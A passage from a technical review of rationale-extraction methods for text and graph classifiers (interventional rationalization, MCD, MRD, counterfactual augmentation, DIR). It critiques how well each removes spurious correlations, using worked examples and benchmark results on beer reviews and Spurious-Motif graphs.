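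The correlation runs along the path T ← U → S → Y. This is a backdoor path, because it begins with an arrow pointing into T. Backdoor adjustment removes its influence by computing

P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σᵤ P(Y | T = t, U = u) P(U = u),

a standard formula that also appears in *Practically Effective Adjustment Variable Selection in Causal Inference* (2025). An ordinary conditional probability would weight the brands by P(U | T) instead of P(U). Among reviews with a good taste sentence, 90% are of good brands, and this surplus produces the 0.756. The adjusted calculation gives both kinds of brand equal weight. The probability of a good score is 0.82 for good brands and 0.18 for bad ones, so the average is 0.5 whatever the taste sentence says. For the smell sentence, the same calculation gives 0.9 and 0.1, so its effect survives.

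According to *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016), the variables used in the formula must block every backdoor path, and none may be a descendant of the treatment, the variable whose effect one wants to know. The brand meets both conditions here, but the sum cannot be computed if the dataset does not record the brand.

### Labels as a substitute for the confounder

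*Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies backdoor adjustment to rationale extraction. Its opening example is a criminal case in which a defendant punched someone during a trivial quarrel, and the victim fell, hit his head and later died. The correct charge is manslaughter, but intentional homicide is more common and usually appears with words about violence and death. A model can therefore predict intentional homicide from those words and ignore the words that indicate negligence.

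The method's causal graph has arrows from the text X to the rationale R and from the rationale to the label Y. A confounder C, called the context prior, has arrows to all three. It determines which words appear in the text, biases the selector, and affects the label. This creates two backdoor paths, X ← C → R and R ← C → Y, and the method adjusts for C on both.

Since C is unobserved, Yue and colleagues use the set of possible labels in its place. They follow earlier work in treating labels as visible effects of the hidden confounder. Each label i gets a vector cᵢ, and its weight P(cᵢ) is its share of the data. For the selector, the adjustment becomes

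P(R | do(X)) = Σᵢ P(R | X, K = g(X, cᵢ)) P(cᵢ)

where K combines the text with one label vector. The calculation for a single word has four steps:

1. An encoder turns word j into a vector eⱼ.
2. The method compares eⱼ with every label vector and converts the similarities into weights λᵢ that sum to 1.
3. It forms the weighted label vectors λᵢcᵢ and averages them using the label shares P(cᵢ).
4. It adds this average to the word's own vector, after multiplying each by a learned matrix, and a softmax gives the probability of selecting the word.

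In symbols, the last step is

P(mⱼ | do(X)) ≈ softmax(W₁eⱼ + W₂ Σᵢ λᵢcᵢP(cᵢ))

The exact sum would apply the softmax separately for each label and then average the probabilities. The approximation averages the scores first, so each word needs one softmax instead of one per label. The results can differ noticeably. If a word's selection scores are 4 under one label and 0 under another, with equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 0.74 and averaging the scores gives 0.88.

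A more basic problem is that the method treats the label as the confounder. In the method's own graph, the label is a descendant of the rationale, so adjusting for it cannot give the rationale's effect. In the beer example, the probability of a good score is 1 among reviews with good scores and 0 among the others, so the formula's weighted average is 0.5 for every sentence, including the smell sentence. The adjustment would therefore remove the true effect along with the false one.

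Yue and colleagues avoid this because they never compare reviews that share a label. They use the same label vectors and label shares for every review. The selection probability therefore depends only on the text, and a sufficiently flexible ordinary selector could produce the same probabilities. The training loss is still the usual cross-entropy with penalties for length and fragmentation, so the method does not exclude any rationale that MMI would accept, although the added label vectors may lead training to a better one. Liu and colleagues object that confounders are extremely hard to measure because datasets usually do not contain them.

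The graph also fits the reviews poorly. It has an arrow from the selected rationale to the true label Y, but a reviewer's score does not depend on which words a model later selects. The arrow makes sense only if Y is the model's prediction.

### What interventional rationalization achieved

Yue and colleagues trained on the original BeerAdvocate reviews, with the correlations between aspects left in. Averaged over rationales of 10%, 20% and 30% of the text, their F1 against the gold rationales was higher than InvRat's by 10.5 points for appearance, 14.0 for aroma and 1.4 for palate. It was higher than DARE's by only 2.4, 4.2 and 2.1 points, although DARE, an earlier extractor by some of the same researchers, was not designed to remove spurious correlations.

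They also applied the adjustment to the predictor because the length target can force shortcuts into the rationale. If the selector must keep 30% of a review and only 15% concerns the palate, at least half of the rationale has to be about something else. When rationales were short, a version that adjusted only the selector predicted palate ratings about as well as the full method. With longer rationales, the full method kept improving, while the partial version improved slowly or got worse.

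On 134,739 criminal cases, the method predicted the charge with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for InvRat and 85.1% for the standard extractor. NeurJudge, a specialized legal model that gives no rationales, reached 89.9%. Yue and colleagues note that NeurJudge also uses label vectors and suggest that these approximate a causal intervention. Their own gains could equally come from the label vectors, whether or not the method removes any confounding.

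Three annotators with legal and computing knowledge also rated the rationales for 100 cases from 1 to 5. Interventional rationalization averaged 4.29, DARE 4.22, ChatGPT 4.14 and InvRat 3.57. Yue and colleagues write that their method beat DARE on every measure, but DARE scored slightly higher on usefulness (4.57 against 4.52). None of their tests used data with different correlations from the training data, so the results provide little evidence about robustness.

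### D-separation

Liu and colleagues look for a property that identifies the cause even when the confounder isn't measured. In their beer graph, once the smell sentence is known, the taste sentence doesn't help predict the score. If the smell sentence is positive, the probability of a good score is 0.9 whether the taste sentence is positive or negative.

D-separation is a way to read such independences from a graph. To find out whether a set of variables separates A from B, one checks every path between them. There are three patterns:

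- **Chain (A → o → B):** knowing o blocks the path.
- **Fork (A ← o → B):** knowing o blocks the path.
- **Collider (A → o ← B):** the path is blocked unless o or one of its descendants is known.

A set of variables d-separates A from B if it blocks every path between them. The only path between the taste sentence T and the score Y is T ← U → S → Y. Conditioning on the brand U would block this path at the fork, but a selector has no access to the brand. It can instead select the smell sentence S, and conditioning on S blocks the path at the chain.

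Liu and colleagues prove that a rationale Z contains all the direct causes of the label Y in the text X exactly when Z d-separates the remaining text, X∖Z, from Y, provided that the label has no effect on the text. If the selector leaves out a direct cause, an arrow connects that cause to the label and nothing in the rationale can block it, so this half of the proof doesn't need the condition. The other half does, because once Z contains all the direct causes, any path that remained open would have to include an arrow from the label back into the text.

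The theorem only requires the rationale to include the causes. Selecting the entire review also leaves no information outside the rationale, so the method relies on the usual length penalty to keep the rationale short.

### The MCD criterion

The minimum conditional dependence (MCD) criterion turns this property into a training objective. The unselected text is independent of the label given the rationale exactly when the rationale gives the same label probabilities as the full text:

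Y ⊥ X∖Z | Z exactly when P(Y|Z) = P(Y|X)

The selector therefore minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, plus the usual penalty on length and fragmentation:

KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|Z)) + Ω(m)

Neither distribution is known, so a single predictor estimates both. Each training round has three steps:

1. The selector chooses a rationale.
2. The predictor learns to predict the label from the full text and from the rationale. This step does not change the choice of words.
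3. With the predictor fixed, the selector changes its choice to bring the prediction from the rationale closer to the prediction from the full text.

Liu and colleagues present MCD as an alternative to MMI, but with ideal predictors the two have the same solution. Averaged over the data, the divergence is

𝔼[KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|Z))] = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X)

The data fix H(Y|X), so minimizing the divergence means minimizing H(Y|Z), as MMI does. The theorem therefore also applies to MMI. If the label has no effect on the text and the length limit allows the rationale to include every cause of the label, an ideal MMI extractor would find a rationale that separates the rest of the text from the label.

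Any advantage of MCD must then come from training. A likely source is that the predictor receives the whole review in every round, so it can't become dependent on one badly chosen passage. Yu and colleagues dealt with interlocking in a similar way. Liu and colleagues also apply their argument to correlations that the selector creates through its pattern of selection. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) later studied these correlations in clean datasets.

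### Treating spurious features as noise

In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu and colleagues address a remaining weakness of MCD. If the selector starts with neutral text, such as a remark about who sent the bottle, moving to the taste sentence reduces the MCD loss, so the selector may move there first and get stuck. A penalty against shortcuts needs a well-chosen weight, because shortcuts still attract the selector if the penalty is too weak, and neutral text competes with the true rationale if the penalty is too strong.

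Their new criterion, maximizing the remaining discrepancy (MRD), looks only at what remains after the rationale is removed. The selector maximizes

KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|X∖Z))

subject to the same penalties. Removing a neutral sentence or the taste sentence leaves the smell sentence in place, so the label probabilities do not change. Removing the smell sentence changes them. The table gives the average divergences for the beer example.

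| Selected text | MCD (lower is better) | MRD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 0.368 | 0 |
| Taste | 0.231 | 0 |
| Smell | 0 | 0.231 |
| Smell and taste | 0 | 0.368 |

MCD rewards a move from neutral text to taste, while MRD gives both a value of zero and in this sense treats a spurious feature as noise. However, the last row shows that this equality ends once the rationale contains the smell sentence. The taste sentence is then the only informative text left outside, so MRD, unlike MCD, rewards adding it. Only the length limit prevents MRD from adding shortcuts to a rationale that already contains the cause.

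The average MRD divergence equals H(Y|X∖Z) − H(Y|X). Maximizing it makes the discarded text as uninformative as possible about the label. Three-player extractors use a third network for the same purpose, called comprehensiveness, but they also reward prediction from the rationale. MRD drops that reward and trains its predictor only on the full text and the discarded text. The main comparisons accordingly report agreement with gold rationales but not accuracy, so they do not show whether predictions from MRD rationales are robust.

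*Breaking Free from MMI*, a 2025 paper from the same group, changes the objective again to strengthen MMI's weak signal for completing a rationale. A trained network's weight matrices typically respond strongly to inputs in some directions and hardly at all to inputs in others. The paper therefore selects text whose internal representation has a large norm (overall size), as a sign that the network can use it. This method found better rationales than MMI and several of its variants on four text datasets and one graph dataset. But a network can also respond strongly to a shortcut it has learned, so a large norm is evidence that the network uses the text but doesn't establish causation.

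### Tests on correlated beer reviews

The table gives F1 against the gold rationales when the extractors select about 10%, 20% and 30% of each review. All the models use recurrent networks. The figures for InvRat and interventional rationalization come from Yue and colleagues.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard extractor (2023 results) | 23.6 / 42.0 / 30.5 | 37.6 / 43.5 / 36.4 | 24.0 / 27.8 / 22.6 |
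| Standard extractor (2024 results) | 60.0 / 73.5 / 70.3 | 43.5 / 67.7 / 53.9 | 52.4 / 47.0 / 34.0 |
| InvRat | 36.2 / 62.8 / 53.4 | 40.1 / 37.5 / 33.8 | 39.5 / 33.5 / 32.3 |
| Interventional | 54.6 / 68.6 / 60.8 | 51.1 / 52.8 / 49.6 | 40.2 / 36.4 / 32.8 |
| Folded | 52.6 / 79.6 / 62.3 | 52.1 / 65.2 / 49.9 | 42.3 / 45.3 / 34.6 |
| MCD | 63.9 / 82.3 / 73.4 | 65.8 / 72.8 / 60.4 | 53.1 / 50.5 / 42.9 |
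| MRD | 65.7 / 84.1 / 73.5 | 68.1 / 73.6 / 61.2 | 63.5 / 54.1 / 43.0 |

MCD and MRD score highest throughout. When MCD selects 10% of the text for appearance, 94.2% of the words it selects are in the gold sentences. Its F1 of 63.9 is close to the maximum of about 68 for such a short selection.

The first two rows greatly weaken the comparison with older methods. Both show the same standard extractor, trained by Yue and colleagues in 2023 and by Liu and colleagues in 2024, but its F1 for appearance at 10% differs by more than 36 points. One likely reason is that Yue and colleagues trained on about 20 positive reviews of appearance for every negative one, while Liu and colleagues sampled equal numbers of each.

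In the later results, the standard extractor beats interventional rationalization in eight of nine comparisons, and InvRat in all nine. It also beats interventional rationalization in six of nine comparisons on hotel reviews, where aspects are less correlated. The original gains of interventional rationalization may therefore have come more from the training setup than from removing confounding.

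MCD gains an average of 7 points over the stronger version of the standard extractor. About a third of the total gain comes from aroma at 10%, where the standard extractor was very unstable (a standard deviation of 21.7 over five runs). MRD's lead over MCD is under 4 points except for palate at 10%, where it is 10.4. Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence in MCD with the similar Jensen–Shannon divergence changed its F1 by as much as 6.6 points, so the smaller differences between MCD and MRD are not strong evidence that either criterion is better.

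The F1 scores also provide almost no evidence about rationales for bad ratings, because 2,556 of the 2,618 annotated test examples across the three aspects have positive labels. Accuracy does not clearly rank the methods either. At 10%, MCD was 5.7 points more accurate than the folded extractor on appearance but slightly less accurate on aroma and palate.

MCD's most striking result came from replacing the recurrent network with BERT, a pretrained language model. On decorrelated appearance reviews, this raised MCD's F1 from 80.1 to 87.1, but cut the standard extractor's from 72.3 to 14.7 and the folded extractor's from 82.8 to 29.8. Since this dataset has weaker correlations between aspects, the result supports the view that MCD mainly improves training. Liu and colleagues warn that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to settings, and recommend testing new methods on small models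 until researchers understand why.

### Text that the label or a hidden impression produces

MCD's theorem requires that the label have no effect on the text. Liu and colleagues argue that this holds for most datasets, because people first collect the texts and then label them. But in Chang and colleagues' model of a beer review, the overall sentence is an effect of the smell score:

smell sentence → smell score → overall sentence

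An arrow connects the score directly to the overall sentence, so selecting the smell sentence cannot separate them. When the smell sentence is good, a good overall sentence still raises the probability of a good score from 0.9 to 0.988. Under MCD, selecting the smell sentence alone leaves an average divergence of 0.146, and the loss reaches zero only when the selector adds the overall sentence.

If the selector may take only one of the two sentences, MCD cannot distinguish them in this example, because each matches the score 90% of the time and leaves the same divergence. MRD cannot distinguish them either. Removing either sentence changes the predictions by 0.146 on average, so an effect of the label counts as much as its cause. If the overall sentence matched the score 95% of the time, both criteria would select it over the smell sentence. InvRat can penalize the overall sentence when its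 relation to the score differs between environments, but MCD and MRD do not use such differences.

The same applies to the punctuation marks that experimenters add to film and beer reviews according to the label. A mark still gives information about the label once the relevant words are known, so a separating rationale has to include it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge such an exception for colored digits, where someone labels an image and then colors it to match. They correctly point out that a separating rationale still contains all the direct causes. But it may also contain the shortcut, which the method was meant to remove.

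BeerAdvocate reviews also depart from the assumed graph in another way. Liu and colleagues suppose that annotators score the smell from the text, but the reviewers gave the ratings themselves, so a more realistic graph is

smell sentence ← impression of the smell → smell score

The smell sentence is then a noisy measure of the impression, so knowing it does not fully block the paths that pass through the impression. Suppose the brand affects the impression and the taste sentence as before, and the smell sentence and the score each match the impression with probability 0.9. After a good smell sentence, the probability of a good score is 0.88 if the taste sentence is also good and 0.63 if it is bad. The taste sentence still helps predict the score, so the separation criterion favors selecting it too.

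The theorem does not cover this case because its proof assumes that every direct cause of the label is in the text. Here the label does not affect the text, as the theorem requires, but the label's cause is in the reviewer's mind rather than in the text. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) uses toy graphs that cover these complications, including features that the label causes and features measured with noise.

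### Rewriting the text to flip one aspect

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training data instead of the criterion. Plyler, Green and Chi (2021), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, generate altered reviews automatically, without asking people to write them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a standard extractor with MMI.
2. Train language models to fill gaps in the text in a way that is typical of a given label.
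3. Remove the selected rationale from a review and fill the gap with text typical of the opposite label.
4. Give the rewritten review the opposite label.
5. Train a new extractor on the original and rewritten reviews together.

For example, "smells of fresh citrus" might become "smells of wet cardboard", and the smell label changes from good to bad. The favorable sentence about the palate stays the same. The new dataset then contains that sentence in one review with a good smell score and in another with a bad one.

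If every rewrite is correct, the correlation disappears. Suppose the palate sentence matches the smell score in 90% of the original reviews. Each rewrite changes the score but keeps the palate sentence, so the two match in 10% of the rewritten reviews. In the combined data they match half the time, and the palate sentence carries no information about the score. The smell sentence still matches the score as often as before, because each rewrite changes both.

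The procedure depends on the first extractor choosing the right passage. Suppose it selects the palate sentence by mistake in a fraction ε of the reviews, and that these mistakes are unrelated to whether the sentences match the score. If the smell sentence originally matches the score with probability q and the palate sentence with probability p, the probabilities in the combined data are

smell: q − ε(q − ½)
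palate: ½ + ε(p − ½)

The table shows the result when both probabilities start at 90%.

| Reviews with the wrong passage rewritten | Smell sentence matches score | Palate sentence matches score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 50% |
| 20% | 82% | 58% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 58% | 82% |

If the first extractor errs in 20% of reviews, the augmented data clearly favor the smell sentence when the new extractor is trained. If it errs in more than 50%, the augmentation strengthens the shortcut relative to the cause. The first extractor has to be more accurate when the shortcut is stronger. If the palate sentence matches the score 90% of the time and the smell sentence only 80%, the smell sentence predicts the score better after augmentation only if the first extractor errs in fewer than 43% of reviews. An extractor trained with MMI is also especially likely to choose the palate sentence in this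 case.

Unlike the separation criteria, this method can handle an effect of the label. The procedure flips the smell sentence and the score but leaves the overall sentence unchanged, so in the combined data the overall sentence also matches the score half the time. It adds nothing once the smell sentence is known, and MCD would no longer favor selecting it. A real reviewer with a different opinion of the smell would probably have written a different overall sentence, so the rewritten review is not a realistic counterfactual. It is still useful for training because it breaks the correlation between the overall sentence and the score.

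Plyler and colleagues tested the method on RateBeer beer reviews and TripAdvisor hotel reviews, where it produced rationales that better matched the intended aspect. They built correlated and decorrelated versions of the beer data. The correlated version resembles the full collection more closely and makes it harder for the selector to find the right aspect. The rewriting requires a lot of computation, and the language models for the beer reviews alone took a week to train on four GPUs.

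*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) repeats the process, using each improved extractor to choose the passages for the next round of rewriting. It keeps Plyler and colleagues' setup, in which each label has one passage that the extractor should select, often the one a human annotator would choose. Early rewrites can contain many errors, as long as later extractors make fewer. The paper reports better results than the comparison methods in all eight experiments.

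Repetition helps only if the first round moves in the right direction. In the calculation above, an extractor that starts with 20% errors gets data that favor the smell sentence, so further rounds can reduce its errors. If it starts with 80% errors, the data favor the palate sentence and further rounds can make it worse. The standard extractor's results in Chang and colleagues' appearance experiment suggest that such a poor start is possible when reviews are strongly correlated.

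## Invariant rationales in graphs: the motif and base experiment

A selector can choose edges from a graph just as it chooses words from a text. Researchers can also build graphs whose true rationale they know exactly. In *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used such graphs to test a method called DIR. DIR tries to make its own environments by cutting each graph into a rationale and a remainder, then exchanging the remainders between graphs.

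### Graph classification

A graph consists of nodes connected by edges. In a molecular graph, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Graph classification assigns one label to the whole graph, such as "soluble" for a molecule that dissolves in water. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, give the example of the hydroxyl group, an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom, which often makes a molecule soluble. A good rationale for the label "soluble" would be the part of the graph that contains this group.

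A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, such as a code for the type of atom in a molecule. Each layer updates a node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbors, so after three layers its numbers depend on nodes up to three edges away. The network then adds or averages the numbers over all nodes to represent the whole graph, and a classifier predicts the label from the result.

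Each synthetic graph consists of a small shape, called a motif, attached to a larger structure, called a base. The motif may be a "house", a square with a triangular roof (five nodes and six edges), and the base may be a tree. The label is the type of motif, so the base is irrelevant. But if most houses in the training data are attached to trees, a model can predict "house" by recognizing the tree.

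### The causal model

Wu and colleagues divide the graph G into a causal part C, here the motif, and a non-causal part S, here the base. Their structural causal model has the arrows C → G ← S and C → Y, so the motif alone determines the label Y. The two parts can be related in three ways:

- **Independent:** the motif and the base have nothing to do with each other.
- **C → S:** the motif influences the base. For example, each motif might get its matching base with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2.
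- **C ← E → S:** a hidden common cause E, such as the source of the graphs, influences both.

In the second and third cases, the base is correlated with the label. In all three, Y ⊥ S | C holds, meaning that the base gives no further information about the label once the motif is known. The MCD criterion is based on this same separation condition and shares its limits, since both need a cap on the size of the rationale and fail when the label influences the non-causal part.

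The causal model has no arrow from S to C. If it did, changing the base would also change how often each motif occurs, so even the correct model's loss could depend on the base.

A further assumption is that some set of edges separates the two parts. Wu and colleagues give a counterexample. A graph contains several motifs of one type, joined in a line or a ring, and this overall shape is correlated with the motif type. The shortcut is then the arrangement of the motifs, and no selection of edges can remove it without damaging the motifs.

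### The mean and variance of the risk

The intervention do(S = s) gives every graph the same base s and leaves the motifs and labels alone. Let R(s) be the model's risk, meaning its average loss, under this intervention. DIR minimizes

mean over s of R(s) + λ × variance over s of R(s)

The first term rewards predictions that stay accurate whatever the base is. The second penalizes differences in risk between bases. An earlier method, V-REx (risk extrapolation), penalizes the variance of the risk across environments that researchers supply, while DIR uses interventions instead of those environments.

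Wu and colleagues prove that a model that predicts optimally from the true C satisfies both parts of the objective. Its risk is the same for every s, because changing the base affects neither the motif nor the label.

Suppose three motifs are equally common, and each has its matching base in 90% of graphs and each of the other two bases in 5%. A predictor that uses only the base has an average loss of 0.39. Under do(S = tree), every graph has a tree but only a third have the matching motif, a house, so the loss rises to 2.03, compared with 1.10 for random guessing. A predictor that identifies the motif perfectly has zero loss in both cases.

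The mean therefore distinguishes the two predictors clearly, but the variance does not. Setting the base to a ladder or a wheel also gives the base reader a loss of 2.03, so its variance is zero. The penalty matters only when some bases mislead the model more than others. If wheels occurred equally often with all three motifs, the risk under do(S = wheel) would be 1.10 instead of 2.03.

In this example, MMI also favors the motif, because the motif leaves a loss of zero while the base leaves 0.39. In the beer example, by contrast, an exact solution could still be the wrong sentence. So if an ordinary extractor selects the base here, the problem is in training rather than in the criterion. Wu and colleagues say that a network learns the link between base and label much more easily than the correct function.

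### How DIR swaps the remainders

In practice nobody tells the model which edges belong to S, so DIR uses the selector's own division of the graph:

1. A graph neural network computes a vector zᵢ for each node i. The score of the edge between nodes i and j is σ(zᵢ · zⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
2. The selector keeps the fraction r of edges with the highest scores as the rationale. The other edges form the remainder.
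3. A memory bank stores the remainders.
4. DIR pairs each rationale with remainders from other graphs. The pair keeps the label of the graph that supplied the rationale.
5. A second graph neural network encodes the two parts separately. One classifier computes class scores a from the rationale, and another computes class scores b from the remainder. The joint scores are a ⊙ σ(b), where ⊙ multiplies class by class.
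6. For each remainder, DIR averages the loss over the rationales in the current batch, which gives an estimate of R(s). The mean and variance of these estimates train the selector, the second network and the rationale classifier.
7. The remainder classifier learns separately to predict the label of the graph that the remainder came from. This loss changes no other part of the model.

At test time, DIR drops the remainder of the graph and predicts from the rationale alone. In training, it swaps remainders between graphs by combining the class scores from one graph's rationale with those from another's remainder, so it never builds a new graph.

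### One swap by hand

Suppose a graph has a house motif on a tree base, and the selector has correctly chosen the house. The rationale classifier still favors the right class only weakly, with scores of 2 for "house", 1 for "cycle" and 1 for "crane" (all scores here are invented). The remainder classifier has learned to associate trees with houses and wheels with cranes. It gives a score of 2 to the class associated with the base and −2 to the other two, and σ turns these scores into the multipliers 0.88 and 0.12.

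| Remainder | Joint scores (house, cycle, crane) | Probability of "house" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as at test time | 2.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Its own tree | 1.76, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| A wheel from a crane graph | 0.24, 0.12, 0.88 | 0.26 | 1.33 |

When the graph keeps its own tree, the loss is low because the base already predicts the correct label, so the example has little influence on training. After the swap, the base predicts "crane" but the correct label is still "house". The loss is four times as high, which pushes the rationale classifier to recognize the house more strongly.

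If training raises its score for "house" to 6 and lowers the other two to −6, the losses fall to 0.005 with the tree and 0.22 with the wheel. The multipliers are always positive, so they can shrink a score but not change its sign. Once the correct class has a positive score and the others have negative ones, the correct class scores highest with any remainder.

### The Spurious-Motif results

Spurious-Motif contains 18,000 graphs, each with one of three motifs (cycle, house or crane) and one of three bases (tree, ladder or wheel). Each motif gets its matching base with probability b and each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2, so b sets the strength of the shortcut, and b = 1/3 means no correlation. In the test graphs, the bases are independent of the motifs.

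The test graphs are also much larger, averaging 89 nodes against 25 in training. Wu and colleagues added large bases to widen the gap between training and test data, so the test mixes two changes.

The table shows test accuracy in percent, where guessing gives about 33. SAG Pool is an ordinary graph extractor that keeps the highest-scoring nodes.

| Method | Balanced data | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
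|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.99 | 39.69 | 38.93 | 33.61 |
| SAG Pool | 45.23 | 43.82 | 40.45 | 33.60 |
| IRM | 42.26 | 41.30 | 40.16 | 35.12 |
| V-REx | 42.83 | 39.43 | 39.08 | 34.81 |
| DIR without the variance term | 45.87 | 43.81 | 42.69 | 37.12 |
| DIR | 47.03 | 45.50 | 43.36 | 39.87 |

DIR scores highest in every column. At b = 0.9, where ordinary training does no better than guessing, its lead of 6.3 points is much larger than the variation between runs. Swapping alone accounts for 3.5 of those points, and the variance term adds the other 2.8.

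However, DIR also leads by 4.0 points on balanced data, where there is no shortcut to remove. Most of its advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the extra training signal from the swapped pairs. Ordinary training loses 9.4 points between balanced data and b = 0.9, and DIR loses 7.2, so DIR prevents only about a quarter of the drop.

The absolute scores are also low. An accuracy of 39.87% is closer to guessing than to useful classification, and even balanced data gives only 47.03%. Much of the difficulty evidently comes from the larger test graphs or the network itself, rather than from the correlation between base and label.

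The rationales are no more convincing. Wu and colleagues measured precision as the fraction of the five highest-scoring edges that belong to the motif. DIR's precision is 0.257 on balanced data and 0.192 at b = 0.9, while the best of the other extractors reached 0.215 and 0.148. For comparison, the six edges of a house make up about 17% of the edges in an average training graph and 5% in an average test graph.

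DIR makes the task harder by keeping a fixed 25% of each graph's edges on this dataset, which is about nine edges in an average training graph but 33 in an average test graph. Even a perfect selector would have to take more than four fifths of the 33-edge rationale from the base.

The comparison with IRM and V-REx is weak because these methods need environments, and Wu and colleagues gave them random groups of graphs. Random groups have the same shortcut at the same strength, so an invariance penalty has nothing to detect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, compare such groups to ordinary mini-batches, the small random samples that networks train on anyway. The experiment shows that DIR can gain something without environment labels, but it cannot show how DIR compares with InvRat or IRM when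 informative environments exist.

DIR had some outside help, as InvRat did on the film reviews. Wu and colleagues decided when to stop training on this dataset by using validation graphs that lacked the spurious correlation.

### Digits, sentences and molecules

Wu and colleagues also used three datasets made from real data. MNIST-75sp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs of up to 75 small image regions, with random noise added to the test graphs. Graph-SST2 turns sentences from film reviews into graphs of words, labeled positive or negative. Its training and test graphs differ in how many connections the words have, and the test graphs are much smaller. Molhiv contains molecules, and the task is to predict whether each one inhibits HIV.

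The table shows accuracy for the first two datasets and the area under the curve for Molhiv, where random guessing scores 50. The last column gives the score of the remainder classifier, which receives only the edges that DIR discards.

| Dataset | Edges kept | Ordinary training | DIR without variance term | DIR | Discarded part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-75sp | 80% | 12.71 | 17.74 | 20.36 | 17.09 |
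| Graph-SST2 | 60% | 81.44 | 81.74 | 83.29 | 81.14 |
| Molhiv | 80% | 76.20 | 76.05 | 77.05 | 51.13 |

DIR's gain on the digits is large relative to ordinary training, but an accuracy of 20% is still poor with ten classes. A network with no invariance penalty that adds counts of small substructures to its input reached 19.03%. The Molhiv gain of 0.85 points is smaller than the variation between runs of ordinary training.

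These rationales also explain little, since they keep 60% to 80% of the edges. For Graph-SST2, Wu and colleagues show that DIR highlights phrases such as "majestic achievement" and "worst dialogue", which are plausible reasons for the label. But the discarded part predicts the label almost as well as the rationale does, so the rationale is far from comprehensive and leaves out other evidence in the sentence. On Molhiv, by contrast, the discarded fifth of the bonds is almost useless for prediction.

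The best weight for the variance term ranged from λ = 0.0001 on the digit dataset to λ = 100 on the sentence dataset. Accuracy fell sharply when λ was too large. During training on Spurious-Motif, the variance rose and then fell almost to zero. The rationales improved mostly during the rise. After that, the selector changed little while the classifier adapted to its choices.

### Independent repetitions

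DIR is still a standard baseline, for example in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025). Other groups that reran it on Spurious-Motif graphs did not reproduce its advantage at high bias. The table gives test accuracy at b = 0.9.

| Study | Ordinary training | DIR |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 33.61 | 39.87 |
| Miao and colleagues | 38.57 | 37.61 |
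| Chen and colleagues | 49.64 | 41.90 |

Miao and colleagues tuned DIR extensively and suggest that it scored lower because they used a different graph network. At weaker bias, DIR still beat ordinary training in their tests, by 5.6 points at b = 0.5 and 2.1 at b = 0.7. On Graph-SST2 and Molhiv, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

The table's figures from Chen and colleagues come from graphs in which only the base is a shortcut. On these graphs, DIR did worse than ordinary training at every shortcut strength, and its results varied widely, with standard deviations of 9 to 15 points. In a second version, the node features were also a shortcut. DIR then beat ordinary training by 9.1 points at b = 0.33 and 2.4 at b = 0.6, but fell 2.8 points behind at b = 0.9. When the data were shuffled to remove the difference between training and test graphs, ordinary training reached about 88.7%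 on both versions, so the motifs are quite recognizable under those conditions.

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of method. Miao and colleagues also tried PNA, a network that summarizes a node's neighbors in several ways. With ordinary training and no selector, it reached 61.40% at b = 0.9, 19.5 points above DIR's best score in the three studies.

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, still describe Spurious-Motif as one of the most challenging tests of graph rationales. Their method passes the selected graph through the selector again, so each pass can lower the scores of more edges. With PNA and additional training, it reached 59.44%, about the same as plain PNA did in 2022.

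The same method can score very differently on this benchmark from one study to another. Miao and colleagues' extractor, GSAT, adds random noise to the edges to limit how much information passes through. With the type of network that Wu and colleagues used, GSAT scored 53.11% in its original study and 41.27% in the study by Cai and colleagues. A lead of a few points in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that one criterion is better than another.

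The *GOOD* benchmark (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) has separate versions for changes in graph size and changes in the base, which Spurious-Motif mixes. It also distinguishes a new correlation between familiar bases and labels from bases that never occur in training. When the correlation changed, DIR scored 72.14% and ordinary training 81.44%. With new bases, they scored 61.50% and 68.66%.

The second result fits a limitation that Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The memory bank holds only remainders from the training graphs, so it cannot prepare the model for a star-shaped base if no training graph has one. Gui and colleagues likewise note that DIR only recombines what is in the training data. DIR had the best score in three of their comparisons, all on real molecules with a changed correlation. In one, where the correlation involved molecule size, DIR scored 72.61, compared with 63.26 for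 ordinary training.

This benchmark also supplied proper environments to IRM and V-REx, but they did about as well as ordinary training when the correlation changed. IRM reached 80.71% and V-REx 81.56%. The benchmark deliberately gives the training environments similar correlations so that the test data clearly differ from all of them. As in the punctuation example, shortcuts of nearly equal strength give an invariance penalty only a weak signal.

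### The circularity of the swaps

InvRat receives its environments from outside the model, while DIR creates them from the remainders, which are the selector's estimate of S. A swap changes only the base if that estimate is correct; otherwise, it is no longer an intervention on the base.

If the selector keeps the bases and discards the motifs early in training, the memory bank will contain motifs. DIR may then pair the tree from a house graph with the crane from another graph and label the pair "house", because the supposed rationale came from a house graph. A real graph with a crane on a tree would be labeled "crane". The swap therefore breaks the true link between motif and label but keeps the spurious link between the tree and "house".

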